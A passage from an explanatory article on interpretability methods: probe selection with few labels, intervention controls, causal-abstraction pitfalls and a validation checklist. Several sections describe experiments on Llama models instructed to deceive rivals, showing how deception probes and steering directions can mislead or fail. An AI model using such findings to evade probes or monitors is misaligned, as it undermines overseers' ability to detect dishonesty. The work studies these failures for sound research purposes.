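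If the search has already produced a short list of candidates, however, choosing among them is cheap. Lee, Yao and Finn prove that to select the best of $N$ candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen inputs, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. With a gap of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, two candidates require 36 labels and a hundred require only 67. Labelling the inputs on which the candidates disagree most is cheaper still. In one of their image experiments, a single such label was enough, and in others, four labels gave better results than two competing methods achieved with 128. But labels can only select the right candidate if it is on the list.

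A search can arguably still be called label-free if it uses labels only to choose among or calibrate the candidates that satisfy the constraint, and if the number of labels does not grow with the size of the activations or the dataset. This would include CCS with one label for its sign but exclude a Bellman probe that needs the true reward at every step. Labels can also enter less visibly, when researchers use them to balance a dataset, choose a layer or pick the best of several runs. To check whether the constraint contributes anything, researchers can fit an ordinary probe to the same few labels and see whether the search works better.

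### What an intervention can show

Labels cannot show whether the network uses the quantity that a probe reads, which is what interventions test.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) applied this test to a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without searching ahead. The concept was the absolute pin, in which a piece may not leave the line between its own king and an attacker. A linear probe detected pins far better than three baselines, which used the raw board, an untrained model and random labels. The researchers then shifted the activations along the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin, and the model's predicted value of the position changed.

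That effect was not specific to pins, so it did not show that the model uses pins to evaluate positions. The researchers also tried a placebo direction, for the broader concept of a king standing in line with a piece that moves along lines, such as a rook. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, yet pushes of the same size along it had a larger effect. A random direction would have been a weaker control, since most directions in a large activation space barely affect what later layers compute.

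The model's recommended move also rarely changed, even though the range it gave for the position's value often did, possibly because the push raised or lowered the value of every move by a similar amount. A test of value in the Pong policy network would have the same problem. The choice of action depends on how the options compare, so changing the value of the whole state might not change the action, even if the researcher had found the right direction.

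An intervention can also make the wrong candidate look better. Jayabahu added each of the two fitted directions, in varying amounts, to the activations of a model instructed to deceive rivals. On trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged only from 37 to 52 per cent with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, but from 16 to 93 per cent with the direction fitted on ally trials. The direction that tracked the truth better therefore had less effect on behaviour. Neither result shows that the model became more or less honest, because a model that says "1" more often will also tell the truth more often when the bit is 1.

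If removing a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence too. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction does not test whether it is necessary. The network may carry the same information along other directions, and in Jayabahu's removal experiments the bit remained readable afterwards. Researchers should fit a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is gone.

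Interventions also need inputs that separate the candidates. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) describes one component of Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate people. Removing the component lowered the network's score for knight forks, moves in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, by an average of 2.78. Removing any other component of the same kind in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14. The researchers had concluded that the component detected forks. But when they tested forks by pawns, removing it raised the score by only 0.10. Further tests suggested that it supports knight moves that make real threats and suppresses pointless ones. The original examples were all knight moves, so they could not separate "fork" from "strong knight move".

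### Why the candidate functions need a limit

The probes above were mostly linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without a restriction to linear maps. It studies *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher writes down an algorithm and looks for a map that locates its intermediate variables in the activations.

The text "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". One algorithm for this task has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test a map, the researcher replaces this variable in the activations with its value from a text where the first person is the giver. If the map is right, the network should now answer "Ben".

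Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under these further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

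The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable itself and store it in one coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate, the map converts the result into activations that lead to the required output, so the map carries out the algorithm rather than the network.

Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. Using an eight-layer map, they aligned the algorithm for the giving task almost perfectly with a 410-million-parameter language model at every stage of its training, including before training began. They could also align the algorithm with smaller models that never learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

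The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so it had partly memorised the names. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a partial defence. Ahuja and colleagues could allow any invertible encoder because their known mechanism governed the whole hidden state. Here the algorithm's variables leave some coordinates unused, and the map can store information about the input in them.

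Restricting the map to linear functions is an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual reason: later parts of a system can probably read linearly decodable information easily. It also notes that some neuroscientists consider linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too can perform part of the task themselves.

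### Controls for the search itself

Control comparisons measure how well a search does when the concept is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a standard one, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

This control can overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe on a Llama model included the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82.4 per cent of the time, but the control probe did so 88.2 per cent of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by guessing common ones. The same thing happened in all six models tested, and without the control the researchers would have reported six false findings. When the probe had to name the category a word belongs to, it reached at least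 93 per cent on two models, while the control stayed at or below 20 per cent.

Researchers can test an unlabelled search by breaking the relation it relies on, since there are no labels to randomise. For antisymmetry, they can pair each position with the partner of a different position. For conservation, they can pair each state with a later state from another trajectory. If the loss stays just as low on new data, the candidates are flexible enough to fit almost any pairing. Running the search on an untrained network shows what the inputs and the architecture contribute without training.

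Neither control excludes impostors. Material balance could pass both, since a trained chess network probably represents it.

Refitting a probe can also create differences that are not in the network. Jayabahu gave 14 instructions about deceiving rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a probe fitted once and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the instruction with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified new ally trials perfectly. A frozen probe can also fail. On Gemma-2-9B, one fitted to stated bits fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, whereas a refitted probe reached 1.000.

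### Checking a new constraint

A researcher with a new constraint could run the checks in this order, since the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Work out on paper which other functions satisfy the constraint, and name the most plausible ones. If a second relation excludes them, add it.
2. Check that the inputs make the constraint informative, which side swaps would not do for the chess engine Leela.
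3. Start with linear candidates, run the search from several starting points, and keep every distinct solution with a low loss.
4. Repeat the search with broken pairs and on an untrained network. Discard solutions that do no better than these controls on new data.
5. Build inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, allowing for a reversed sign. If no such inputs exist, report the candidates as indistinguishable.
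6. Label the inputs with the largest disagreements, and report every label used, including those used to choose layers or settings. Fit an ordinary probe to the same labels for comparison.
7. Before intervening, write down what each candidate predicts. Then push the activations by the same amount along the target direction and along the directions of its rivals.
8. Freeze the chosen probe and test it on new kinds of input. If it fails, refit it there to find out whether the information has disappeared or is now stored along a different direction.
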